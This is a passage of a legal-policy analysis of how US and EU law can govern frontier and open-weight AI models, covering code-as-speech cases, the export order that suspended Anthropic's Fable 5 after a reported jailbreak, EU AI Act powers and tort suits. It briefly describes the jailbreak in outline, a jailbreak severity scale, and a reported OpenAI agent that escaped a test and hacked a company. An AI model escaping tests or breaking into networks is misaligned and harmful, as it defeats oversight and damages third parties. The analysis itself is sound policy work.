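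A recent gun case bears on both situations. Defense Distributed publishes files that let a 3D printer make a working plastic pistol, and New Jersey made it a crime to distribute such files to residents without a gun manufacturer's licence. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), the Third Circuit held that the First Amendment covers some computer code, but not purely functional code "with no actual or intended expressive use". The company lost because its complaint gave too few facts to show which kind its files were. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026), the ruling nevertheless improves technology companies' chances of protection, depending on how expressive judges find their code.

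The Third Circuit refused to rehear the case in April (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won’t revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). In August, Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more". The Court then told New Jersey to respond (Edwards, 2026, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*).

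No court appears to have decided whether model weights are speech. Under the Third Circuit's test, a publisher of weights would need to show an expressive use, which the university group could do more easily than a company. Even some critics of AI regulation doubt that the encryption cases are enough. Dean Ball, who proposed regulating large developers by their spending, has called for better arguments than "'code is speech' copium" (slang for wishful thinking). In *The Once And Future Fable #5*, thezvi quotes him asking who outside the laboratories could bring a free-speech suit, and on what facts.

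### A ban comes too early and a penalty too late

If courts did treat weights as speech, a legislature could still avoid the faults that the judges found in *Bernstein*. The export rules let officials refuse a licence on broad national-security grounds. Their 90-day limit no longer applied once officials referred an application to the president, and no court could review a refusal. A licensing law for open weights could have clear criteria, a firm deadline and quick judicial review. But an official would still have to judge what a model might tell people before the public had seen the model. A flat ban would be harder to defend because it would lack these procedural safeguards.

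New Jersey punishes people after they distribute gun files, and a state could do the same with dangerous weights. Mark and Scher point out that since *Bernstein* courts have often upheld rules on software because the rules were about what the software did. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly speech, but still upheld an order that stopped a hacker magazine from posting it. By then the program was on many other websites, and people were wearing its code on T-shirts. A penalty can deter a developer with assets in the United States, but it can't undo a release.

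### What the four drafting strategies miss

Procurement conditions apply only to companies that want government contracts, and a developer that gives its model away may not want one. An agency that hires an American contractor to run an open model can require the contractor to add filters and keep records, but it can't make the original developer change the weights that everyone else downloads. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration also encourages developers to release open models.

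Many open models may also fall outside laws that combine a compute threshold with a revenue test. DeepSeek-V3 used about 3 percent of the compute that California's threshold requires. The revenue test is particularly ill-suited to open release because a developer earns nothing directly from a free download. Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, had sales of about $43 million in 2024, less than a tenth of the $500 million that triggers SB 53's heaviest duties. Non-profit developers such as the Allen Institute for AI may never reach that figure. The test does cover Meta, and would cover Alibaba or Xiaomi if they had trained a model above the compute threshold and California could enforce its law against them.

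A large developer covered by the law can follow every required procedure and still release dangerous weights, unless its own safety framework forbids it. SB 53's security provisions concern unreleased weights, so they stop applying to a model once its weights are published. Incident reporting also weakens, because the deadline runs from when the developer discovers an incident, and a developer that can't see how people use its model may first learn of an attack from the news.

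A knowledge requirement has the same problem. When a company hosts a model, its logs may show that someone is planning an attack, and a prosecutor can use them as evidence of what the company knew. The publisher of an open model has no such logs. It would be liable only for what it knew on the day of release, and only if knowing about a dangerous capability is enough under the law. A recklessness standard works better here because a court could ask whether the developer ignored a serious risk when it released weights it could not take back.

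### Modified models and foreign publishers

An open model can become more dangerous after its developer has met every legal duty. Suppose a company accurately tests a model, finds that it performs poorly on biology and publishes its weights. A year later, another group trains the model further on specialised data, and the new version can help a novice make a pathogen. The second group has probably used too little compute to count as a frontier developer under SB 53, so the act's main duties don't apply to it.

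A legislature could extend the definition of a developer to anyone who modifies a model. But if it included every modification, thousands of students and hobbyists would owe duties they couldn't afford to meet. If it set a minimum amount of compute, as California's vetoed SB 1047 did, a small but dangerous modification could fall below the threshold. If it singled out modifications that add knowledge of pathogens, a court might treat the rule as content-based. Someone who uploads a model anonymously may ignore the law under any of these definitions.

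Foreign publishers have a weaker claim to free speech than American ones. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2020), the Supreme Court held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. American users could still invoke their own right to receive information, as the reader of foreign propaganda did in *Lamont*. Enforcement is the bigger difficulty, because a state attorney general can hardly collect a penalty from a Beijing laboratory with no American assets, or make it hand over its test results.

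### How close are open models to the frontier?

Edwards and Emberson, of the research institute Epoch AI, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models were about four months behind the best models overall. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the lag on cyber tasks was four to seven months.

The leading open models are Chinese. ACLU of Oklahoma quotes an observer named Lambert, who says Chinese organisations release "the most notable open models and datasets". More recent scores on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, fit that description. In September 2026, Xiaomi reported a score of 46.3 for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, ahead of two other Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 at 45 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 at 44. The top closed model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58.

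The 12-point gap doesn't convert directly into months. Estimates of the lag may also be too short, since developers can tune a model to do well on popular tests without making it equally good at unfamiliar work. But in a particular skill, such as finding software flaws, an open model may catch up sooner than the average suggests.

If the lag is four to seven months, a dangerous capability that first appears in a closed model in January could be free to download between May and August. Even if the closed model's developer had tested it carefully, filtered its answers and guarded its weights well, those precautions would have delayed the public's exposure by only a few months, unless defences had improved in the meantime or open developers had chosen not to publish. California reviews its definitions once a year, which would be too slow to change the law before the open release.

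### The case for open release

Restricting open models would have real drawbacks. Researchers need the weights to study how a model works inside. With the weights, they can also repeat an experiment on exactly the same model years later, whereas a company may change or withdraw a hosted model. Open models also let outsiders check a developer's claims. A hospital can use an open model to look for weaknesses in its own network without sending sensitive data to another company, and no supplier can end its access.

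The case for open weights is also economic. In an August 2026 industry letter, Microsoft (2026) and its co-signatories argue that open weights encourage competition and give Americans more control over the technology they rely on. Microsoft has a stake in this argument because it sells computing services and gains when more people run their own models, but small firms and universities do benefit from models they could never afford to train.

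Defenders of open release also argue that a law should count only marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what people can already do with books, search engines and other software. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a way to assess it. An analyst names a specific threat, establishes how serious it is without open models and how well existing defences work, and then looks for evidence that open models make it worse. The analyst then asks how easily society could defend itself against the added risk and states what remains uncertain. The paper found that most existing research was too limited to show how much risk open models added. In July 2024 NTIA recommended that the government monitor open models rather than restrict them at that stage.

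Experiments on whether language models help people plan biological attacks have had mixed results. In a 2024 study by RAND, a research organisation, teams planned attacks with or without a language model, and the researchers found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. A year later, Anthropic ran a small trial using Claude Opus 4 without its usual safeguards. Participants who used the model wrote plans for acquiring a weapon that scored about two and a half times as high as those of participants who had only the internet. Opus 4 was a closed model, but developers of open models have since had well over a year to catch up. Neither experiment tested whether anyone could carry out a plan in a laboratory, which is much harder than writing one.

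The size of the marginal risk depends on what the comparison includes. SB 53's exclusion for publicly available information doesn't cover what people can get from other foundation models, so a developer can't use it by showing that another company's open model gives the same answers. Some supporters of open release would call this unfair, since blocking the developer's model does little good while the other one is still available.

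But comparing each release only with earlier open models has a serious flaw. Suppose each new model raises a novice's chance of making a pathogen by one percentage point over the last one. No single release looks alarming, but after ten releases the chance has risen by ten points. People who make the marginal-risk argument are right that a law should not punish a developer for repeating what is in a library. SB 53's comparison with sources other than AI is still the better way to decide which capabilities are too dangerous to publish. A regulator could then consider existing open models when deciding whether the benefits of restricting one more release outweigh the drawbacks.

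### Rules that might survive a challenge

A legislature could require developers, before publishing a model's weights, to test the model as an attacker might use it, without safeguards and with extra training. OpenAI did this voluntarily in 2025 before releasing its gpt-oss models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how the company trained a version to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking. That version did worse than OpenAI's closed o3 model, which the company had rated below its "High" danger level. The gpt-oss version might have added slightly to the biological capabilities already available from other open models.

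A duty to test leaves the decision to publish with the developer, so it resembles a prior restraint much less than a licence does. But it also lets the developer publish after a bad result. A legislature could add liability for recklessness, with the test report as evidence of what the developer knew. It could also forbid releases that pose an unreasonable risk of autonomous cyberattacks. Such a ban might allow a developer to host a model but not to publish its weights, because only a host can monitor use and close accounts.

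Another option is staged release, in which developers would offer a model through their own service for some months before publishing the weights. This would give testers time to find problems and software companies time to fix flaws. A fixed delay for every model above a compute threshold wouldn't depend on content or give officials any discretion. Mark and Scher note that content-neutral rules on the time, place and manner of speech don't need the procedural safeguards that a licensing scheme needs. A court would still ask whether the delay was longer than necessary.

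Developers have released models gradually before. In 2019 OpenAI published GPT-2 in four sizes over about nine months, starting with the smallest, while it watched for misuse. Giving weights to a limited group first is riskier. Meta shared its first Llama model only with approved researchers in 2023, and someone leaked the weights online about a week later. The leading open models are Chinese and the frontier moves quickly, so a six-month delay could also leave American open models out of date by the time they are released. The delay would do little to protect people from pathogens, because vaccines and hospitals don't improve much in six months.

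The third approach is to regulate websites that host model weights for download, such as Hugging Face. A state could require them to verify who uploads a large model and to check that a test report comes with it. Section 230 would be an obstacle. This 1996 federal law generally protects websites from liability for what their users post and overrides conflicting state laws, so Congress is better placed to impose such a duty. An order to remove a model because it explains how to grow a virus would also raise the problem of regulating content again. An order based on a model's ability to break into networks would be easier to defend, with *Corley* as a precedent.

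Cloud companies are a more promising target for regulation because, as *Beyond Release* (2025) points out, people who have a model's weights still need computing infrastructure to run it. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters in total. At one byte each, they take up 671 gigabytes, about 21 times the memory of a top gaming graphics card. Many people who wanted to run such a model would have to rent the hardware, and a law could require the cloud company to verify large customers and act on signs of an attack. Checking a customer's identity regulates a business transaction, so the free-speech risk is low, though monitoring what customers ask a model would be more open to challenge.

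When a model comes from a foreign laboratory, the only businesses a state can regulate may be the American companies that host the weights or rent out cloud computers to run them. Users can avoid both by downloading the weights from a site abroad, such as Alibaba's ModelScope, and renting computers there too. They don't need a cloud company if the model is small enough to run on a laptop.

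## Can export controls or European regulation fill the gaps?

The US Commerce Department and the European Commission can both act against a frontier developer without relying on any state AI law. Commerce controls which technology may be exported or shared with foreigners, and the Commission supervises general-purpose models on the European market. In June 2026, a Commerce order led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models worldwide. The state laws do not expressly empower officials to order such a shutdown.

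### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards, especially against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and the German broadcaster DW reports that Anthropic mostly restricted it to vetted organisations.

Anthropic received a letter from Commerce at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time that Friday. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the letter directed the company to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic employees, and gave no details of the national-security concern. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access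 to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the directive as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

The cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic, however, said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws.

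Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later added that in one case the model had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. But every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models it tested, so anyone with the Amazon report could check it. The government published no evidence of its own. Unless someone refutes Anthropic's comparison, "cyber weapon" looks like an exaggeration.

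Commerce allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Fable 5 became available again the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter seen by Reuters that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and address them, according to DW. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests. The company promised the government early access to future models that surpass existing ones in areas relevant to national security.

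The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* describes Lutnick's conditions as what Anthropic had to accept to get the model back online. They resemble the terms of a licence, except that officials negotiated them with one company while its product was off the market.

### Is answering a question an export?

Commerce acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The department can send a company an "is informed" letter, telling it that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public comment period that a new regulation usually needs. Commerce had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Wilful violations of the act can carry up to 20 years in prison, so Anthropic had good reason to comply before disputing the requirement.

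Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule on military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, such as Russia and China. Yet the order covered foreign nationals from every country, and the letter didn't explain which military-intelligence use it meant. The letter also cited a provision that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

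Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Giving a foreign engineer a copy of Fable 5's weights would probably qualify. But a customer only sends a question and receives an answer, without getting the weights. The Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not in itself a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law didn't cover such access.

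The Commerce Department could reply that foreign laboratories can use a model's answers to distil a copy. Harvard Law Review counters that the regulations exclude ordinary software's object code from the deemed-export rule, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it.

Rozenshtein also suggests that some of the answers themselves could count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to develop or use hacking software. This theory fits the danger better, but the letter named two models and no particular kind of answer. It would also weaken the government's position in a free-speech case, because a control that depends on what an answer explains looks like a content-based rule.

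Rozenshtein, writing before the letter was public, thought the legal basis was plausible. The Harvard Law Review later described it as novel and uncertain. That description seems fairer where ordinary customers are concerned, but Commerce has a good case for controlling foreign employees' access to model weights.

In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless argues for the government that export controls have always covered intangible technology, and that if officials believe a jailbreak has given foreigners a dangerous capability, they should stop the access first and settle the technical merits later. That approach makes sense for a secret that no one can recover once it is out, but much less sense if foreigners can get the same help from the Chinese model Kimi.

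### The customer that sued

Anthropic complied and negotiated, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued the federal government in Washington, D.C., on 23 June. The American company had built its platform on Fable 5. It said the shutdown had done "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business and asked the judge to vacate the order, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

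Legion claimed a contractual right to use the model. It argued that the order exceeded both the Export Control Reform Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The emergency powers act bars the president from restricting "informational materials", and Legion said this limit protected Fable 5.

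The government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and there is no known ruling on its claims. A judge may dismiss the case as moot. Courts sometimes let such a case continue if the government could repeat a short-lived order against the same plaintiff, but Legion would have to show a realistic prospect of another order.

Congress also exempted export-control decisions from most of the statute people normally use to challenge federal agencies. A plaintiff therefore has to argue mainly that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, so a First Amendment claim is more useful here than in most disputes with a regulator.

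Both encryption cases, *Bernstein* and *Junger*, challenged export licensing. If a model's answers are speech, an order to stop answering until officials grant a licence looks like a prior restraint. Foreigners living in the United States have First Amendment rights, unlike organisations abroad, and American users could again invoke their right to receive information. The Commerce Department would argue that it restricted two products because of what they could do, regardless of topic. A challenger would reply that officials acted because of what Fable 5 had written about software flaws.

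A developer could also claim retaliation, which doesn't require a court to treat AI outputs as speech. Defense Secretary Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic, and the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar cyber capabilities. Neither fact proves that Commerce meant to retaliate, but another judge would probably take the claim seriously because Judge Lin found retaliation in the Pentagon dispute.

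When Dean Ball asked in June who could bring a free-speech suit, he was in effect calling for test cases. Page reports in The Free Press that Ball was about to join OpenAI, which gave him an interest in the answer. Legion shows that a customer can at least file a suit, but the government could argue that its order never barred an American company from using Fable 5 and that Anthropic chose to switch the model off for everyone. A foreign security researcher at an American university who used the model to find flaws and publish them would be a better plaintiff, because the order cut off her access directly and affected work that is plainly expressive.

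### What an export order can and cannot stop

The order avoided several of the coverage gaps in state law. Because it named two models, it applied regardless of their training compute, Anthropic's revenue or the company's willingness to sell to the government. It also affected use inside the company, since some of Anthropic's staff are foreign nationals. Rozenshtein warns that a control like this could keep out the researchers needed to fix the problem.

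But an export order covers only foreigners. An American planning to attack a hospital in Ohio lost access to Fable 5 only because Anthropic couldn't distinguish him from a foreign user. Greenberg Traurig now advises companies to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. If developers build reliable controls, the next order may not affect any American customer's access. And if a model breaks out of a test in California and damages another American company, probably no export has occurred.

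The Commerce Department also can't do much about published weights, because the export regulations exempt software that is already widely available. It could try to stop an American developer from publishing a model by naming the model in a letter before its release, but the developer could then challenge the order much as Bernstein did. It has no comparable power over Moonshot, which doesn't need an American licence to publish a model it trained in China.

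Commerce also had no published standard for how much help with hacking is too much. Anthropic argued that if the government applied the same test to everyone, new releases across the industry would essentially stop, since no developer can prevent every jailbreak. After the order, Anthropic began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a jailbreak on four points:

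- how far it takes the user beyond existing tools;
- how many different attacks it helps with;
- how easily someone could turn it into a real attack;
- how easily others could find it.

The Amazon technique would score low on the first point if Anthropic's comparison is right. However, the companies drafting the scale would also be judged by it, and nobody is required to follow it.

The government can get a similar result without issuing an order. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that by 1 July officials had asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. A company that has just seen a competitor lose its best product will find such a request hard to refuse, and a court has much less to review when the request is informal.

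Congress could create a proper shutdown power. In July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). They introduced it after an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and hacked a technology company, an accident that export law is badly suited to prevent.

### The European Commission's powers

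The EU AI Act applies to any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the developer is based. An American developer generally has to appoint a representative in the EU. The Act's duties for these developers began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. For models that were on the market before the duties began, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

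Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. If the Commission suspects a problem, it can take these steps:

1. It can demand documents and information from the developer.
2. If these aren't enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. The developer must give them access, including to source code if the Commission asks for it.
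3. It can require the developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. It can fine a developer that breaks the rules or refuses to cooperate up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For Google's parent company, 3 percent of 2024 revenue is about $10.5 billion, roughly 10,000 times SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation. The €15 million alternative matters more for a well-funded laboratory with no sales, which SB 53's penalty wouldn't apply to.

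If a developer offers during talks to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can also make that offer binding. Anthropic couldn't have dropped a binding commitment as easily as it dropped its pledge to pause.

The First Amendment doesn't bind the European Commission. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects freedom of expression but allows proportionate limits, and a developer can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts. An American court might refuse, on free-speech or other grounds, to help collect a European fine. The Commission could still collect the fine from the developer's European assets and restrict sales in Europe without an American court's help.

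European law is less exact about how safe a model must be. A voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet their duties. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The code lets each developer define what level of risk it will accept, much as SB 53 does. But unlike California's attorney general, the Commission can require a developer to act if its evaluation of a model raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, even if the developer has kept all its promises.

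### Withdrawal, internal models and American pressure

The Commission doesn't appear to have announced any fine, recall or compelled evaluation of a general-purpose model so far, though it may have made confidential requests for information. Its record with online platforms suggests the first penalty will take a while. It opened a formal investigation of the social network X under a different law in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million two years later.

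A developer can avoid the AI Act by staying out of Europe. In 2024 Meta said it would withhold its upcoming multimodal models from the EU because the regulatory environment was too unpredictable, and some of its later licences denied rights to people and companies based there. A company with many European customers would lose far more by leaving. But if it did leave, the Commission would lose most of its power over the company's model, which could still help someone outside Europe start a pandemic that spreads there.

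Models that developers keep in-house are a bigger gap. The act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Commission expects developers of the riskiest models to manage risks throughout a model's life, which should cover some earlier work on a model intended for sale in Europe. But a model that a company uses only to help build its successors probably falls outside the act. So the EU may have little power to prevent an accident like the July escape, which involved a model OpenAI hadn't yet released.

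The Commission also has to consider how the US government will react. After the fine against X, the State Department barred former commissioner Thierry Breton, who had championed the EU's platform rules, from entering the United States. President Trump has repeatedly threatened tariffs over European digital regulation. Officials in Brussels know that recalling an American company's best model could start a trade dispute, so they might settle for weaker commitments.

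### Comparing the two powers

| | American export order | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Foreigners' access to American models, at home and abroad | General-purpose models on the European market, including open-weight models with systemic risk |
| Main gaps | American users, published weights, accidents inside the country | Models kept in-house, developers that leave Europe, weights people have already downloaded |
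| Speed | Hours | Probably weeks or months, though the Commission can move faster in an emergency |
| Standard | None published | Duties in the act, with details partly left to developers |
| Accountability | A confidential letter and limited court review | Usually at least ten working days to respond, then review by EU courts |

If Amazon had sent its report to the Commission when these powers were in force, the Commission would probably have asked Anthropic for its test results, had experts try the jailbreak, and heard the company's reply. Fable 5 would have stayed on sale during that process. This would have spared customers a needless shutdown if the jailbreak was as minor as Anthropic says, but a delay of several weeks could have been disastrous if it had let attackers disable power grids.

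A statute could combine Commerce's speed with some of Europe's safeguards. It could let an official suspend a model immediately on evidence of a specific danger, then end the suspension after, say, ten days unless a judge extended it. The power should cover American users too. The deadline would also help the government in a free-speech case. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which concerned a state board that censored films, the Supreme Court allowed only a brief restraint before a court ruled and required the censor to be the one to go to court.

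## Can tort law and controls on physical inputs fill the gaps?

An export order or a European recall requires an official willing to act. Tort law, the part of civil law that compensates people for injuries, lets victims sue a developer themselves. It applies no matter how little compute or revenue the developer has, and it doesn't require new legislation.

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test, breaks into a hospital's network and locks its records. A patient dies because her doctors can't see her prescriptions. Her family could sue the developer for negligence, but they would have to prove that the developer owed her a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable developer would have, and that this failure caused her death. The developer would probably blame the hospital for keeping no backups. A nearby clinic that only lost business would usually recover nothing, because negligence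 law rarely covers purely financial losses.

In a product liability claim, the family wouldn't have to prove carelessness, but they would have to show that the agent was a product, that it was defective when it left the developer's hands, and that the defect caused the death. Courts look for a design defect by asking whether a safer design was feasible, or whether the product was as safe as ordinary consumers expect. In Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, the plaintiff relies on the second test, pointing to safety measures that OpenAI had allegedly removed. But strict product liability covers products that a company has put on the market, so it may not apply to an agent that was still in testing.

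A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares, such as the right to clean air. A state can sue to end one, but a private claimant generally has to show a different kind of injury from the one the rest of the public suffers. Courts disagree about whether selling a product can be a nuisance. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court upheld liability for companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing its dangers, but Oklahoma's highest court threw out a nuisance judgment over opioids in 2021.

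Under a California law in force since January 2026, a developer can't escape liability by arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously. Victims still have to prove causation, and they must identify the right defendant when one company builds an agent and another runs it. The Ninth Circuit faced a similar question in August 2026 under the federal hacking law. As Mike Masnick explains on Techdirt's *negligence* page, the court held that a person, never the AI agent, does the "accessing", but this doesn't settle which person.

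### Speech defences in chatbot cases

The First Amendment also limits tort law. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court held that a state restricts speech when its courts award damages for speech, even in a lawsuit between private parties. FIRE's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* cites a tracker that counts nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers. FIRE thinks the chilling effect of liability may be stronger for AI developers than for newspapers, since a developer can't review every answer before its model gives it.

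The older cases mostly favour defendants. Besides the mushroom encyclopedia case, FIRE describes a mother's suit blaming the maker of Dungeons & Dragons for her son's suicide. The Sixth Circuit affirmed the suit's dismissal because the alleged harm came from the game's ideas. Character Technologies relied on such precedents in *Garcia*, according to AEI's *Free speech or culpable conduct*. Judge Conway nevertheless let most of the claims continue in May 2025 but dismissed the one for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

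FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* page notes that a federal defendant has no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately. The settlement ended the case before any appeal. Legal Newsline's *Orlando mom whose son took own life settles AI chatbot suit* reports that Conway confirmed the dismissal on 7 January 2026. By 13 January the law centre representing Garcia had settled all its child-harm claims against Character Technologies, its founders and Google. The best-known ruling against a speech defence for chatbots is therefore one trial judge's provisional view.

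A newer ruling may help plaintiffs more. In June 2026 a California judge upheld a jury verdict against Meta and YouTube for harm to a young user. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* explains that the judge distinguished between harm caused by a platform's content, which the First Amendment may protect, and harm caused by its design features. Meta expects an appeals court to overturn the ruling.

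The distinction is harder to apply to a chatbot, because its design determines its words. In the Florida State University case, the widow says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan his attack. OpenAI replies that it couldn't have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Even if the speech defence fails, she will have to answer those arguments.

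For catastrophic harms, tort claims are therefore about as open to free-speech challenges as statutes are. Claims over an AI agent's break-ins are fairly safe, claims over weapons advice face the same problem a statute would, and claims over poor account monitoring fall in between.

### The suit to freeze development

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits asked a California state court to stop five companies from building more advanced AI. Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI, SpaceX's AI division.

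The plaintiffs bring a single claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets plaintiffs challenge business practices that violate other laws. They argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance. Athrappully (2026) reports in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* that the complaint also relies on state policies favouring safe frontier AI and protecting computers from unauthorised access. The plaintiffs want an immediate injunction barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best current model. Nagle reports in *Just the Docs* that they also want to bar AI systems from directing AI research autonomously.

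The choice of law and court helps with standing, the right to bring the case. Private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with harms from AI, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar theory in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), provided that the spending served the group's existing mission and wasn't for the lawsuit itself. Standing is therefore a smaller obstacle than it looks, at least for a group that can document such spending. Federal courts have been stricter since 2024.

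Causation is harder to prove, because the catastrophe hasn't happened. The plaintiffs can point to break-ins, including access to a government health database. But the best-documented incidents involve OpenAI and Anthropic, and a judge would need evidence against each of the five defendants. The companies' warnings help the plaintiffs show that they knew of the risks, which mattered in the lead paint case. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* quotes the complaint's allegation that the defendants "know there is no reliable method to control their AI systems". If the plaintiffs win by citing those warnings, company lawyers will probably tell executives to stop talking about the risks.

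The companies could also argue that stopping an industry is a decision for the legislature, which chose much milder duties in SB 53. They would probably raise a speech defence too. In *Madsen v. Women's Health Center* (1994), the Supreme Court held that even a content-neutral injunction may burden no more speech than necessary to serve a significant interest. A freeze on all improvement would block even the release of a model that is only better at translation. The proposed bar on autonomous AI research is narrower and regulates conduct, so it has a better chance.

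Enforcement would also be difficult. Phil Aroneanu, who runs the Irreplaceable Education Fund, said a pause requires government inspections and a clear definition of the prohibited work, according to UA.News' *US lawsuit seeks to halt development of new AI models*. A judge could appoint an expert to monitor five companies but has no team of inspectors. The order wouldn't bind other developers or affect weights that people have already downloaded.

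Public reports showed no ruling by late November. Lawyers doubted this kind of case even before the filing, judging by the headline of a September Law360 article, "Sue To Stop AI Armageddon? Not So Fast, Attys Say". The suit seems unlikely to produce a freeze, but it could force the companies to hand over internal documents if it survives an early motion to dismiss.

State governments have a stronger position, since they don't need to show lost money. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and EPIC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* lists a finding of public nuisance among the state's requests. In September the state asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. That motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Eight more states sued OpenAI in October,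 seeking penalties and an order against self-improving models unless the company can ensure the models are aligned with human values.

### Why the threat of damages is too weak

Tort damages can't bring back the dead, and the threat of having to pay them is a weak deterrent to catastrophes because a company can't pay more than it has.

Suppose a developer has $50 billion in assets and a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the company's expected liability is only $50 million because it can pay at most $50 billion. A precaution that halved the risk for $300 million a year would prevent $500 million in expected harm but save the company only $25 million in expected liability. If victims had just an even chance of proving causation, the company would save only $12.5 million. A developer that thought only about liability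 would skip the precaution.

Plaintiffs could easily fail to prove their case. Investigators might never learn which model helped someone make a pathogen, especially if he ran an open model on his own computer. If he used three chatbots and a textbook, each developer could blame the others. And if a pandemic or cyberattack disrupted the whole country, the courts might struggle to hear the cases.

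### Insurance and penalties for near misses

Compulsory insurance would make developers arrange cover in advance for damages larger than they could pay themselves. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Cristian Trout proposes mandatory insurance modelled on nuclear power. American reactor operators must buy private insurance and, if there is a serious accident, contribute to a shared pool. Together, these provide about $16 billion. Trout would make frontier developers strictly liable for critical AI incidents, up to a limit. He expects insurers to monitor developers and press for safer practices because they would have to pay the claims.

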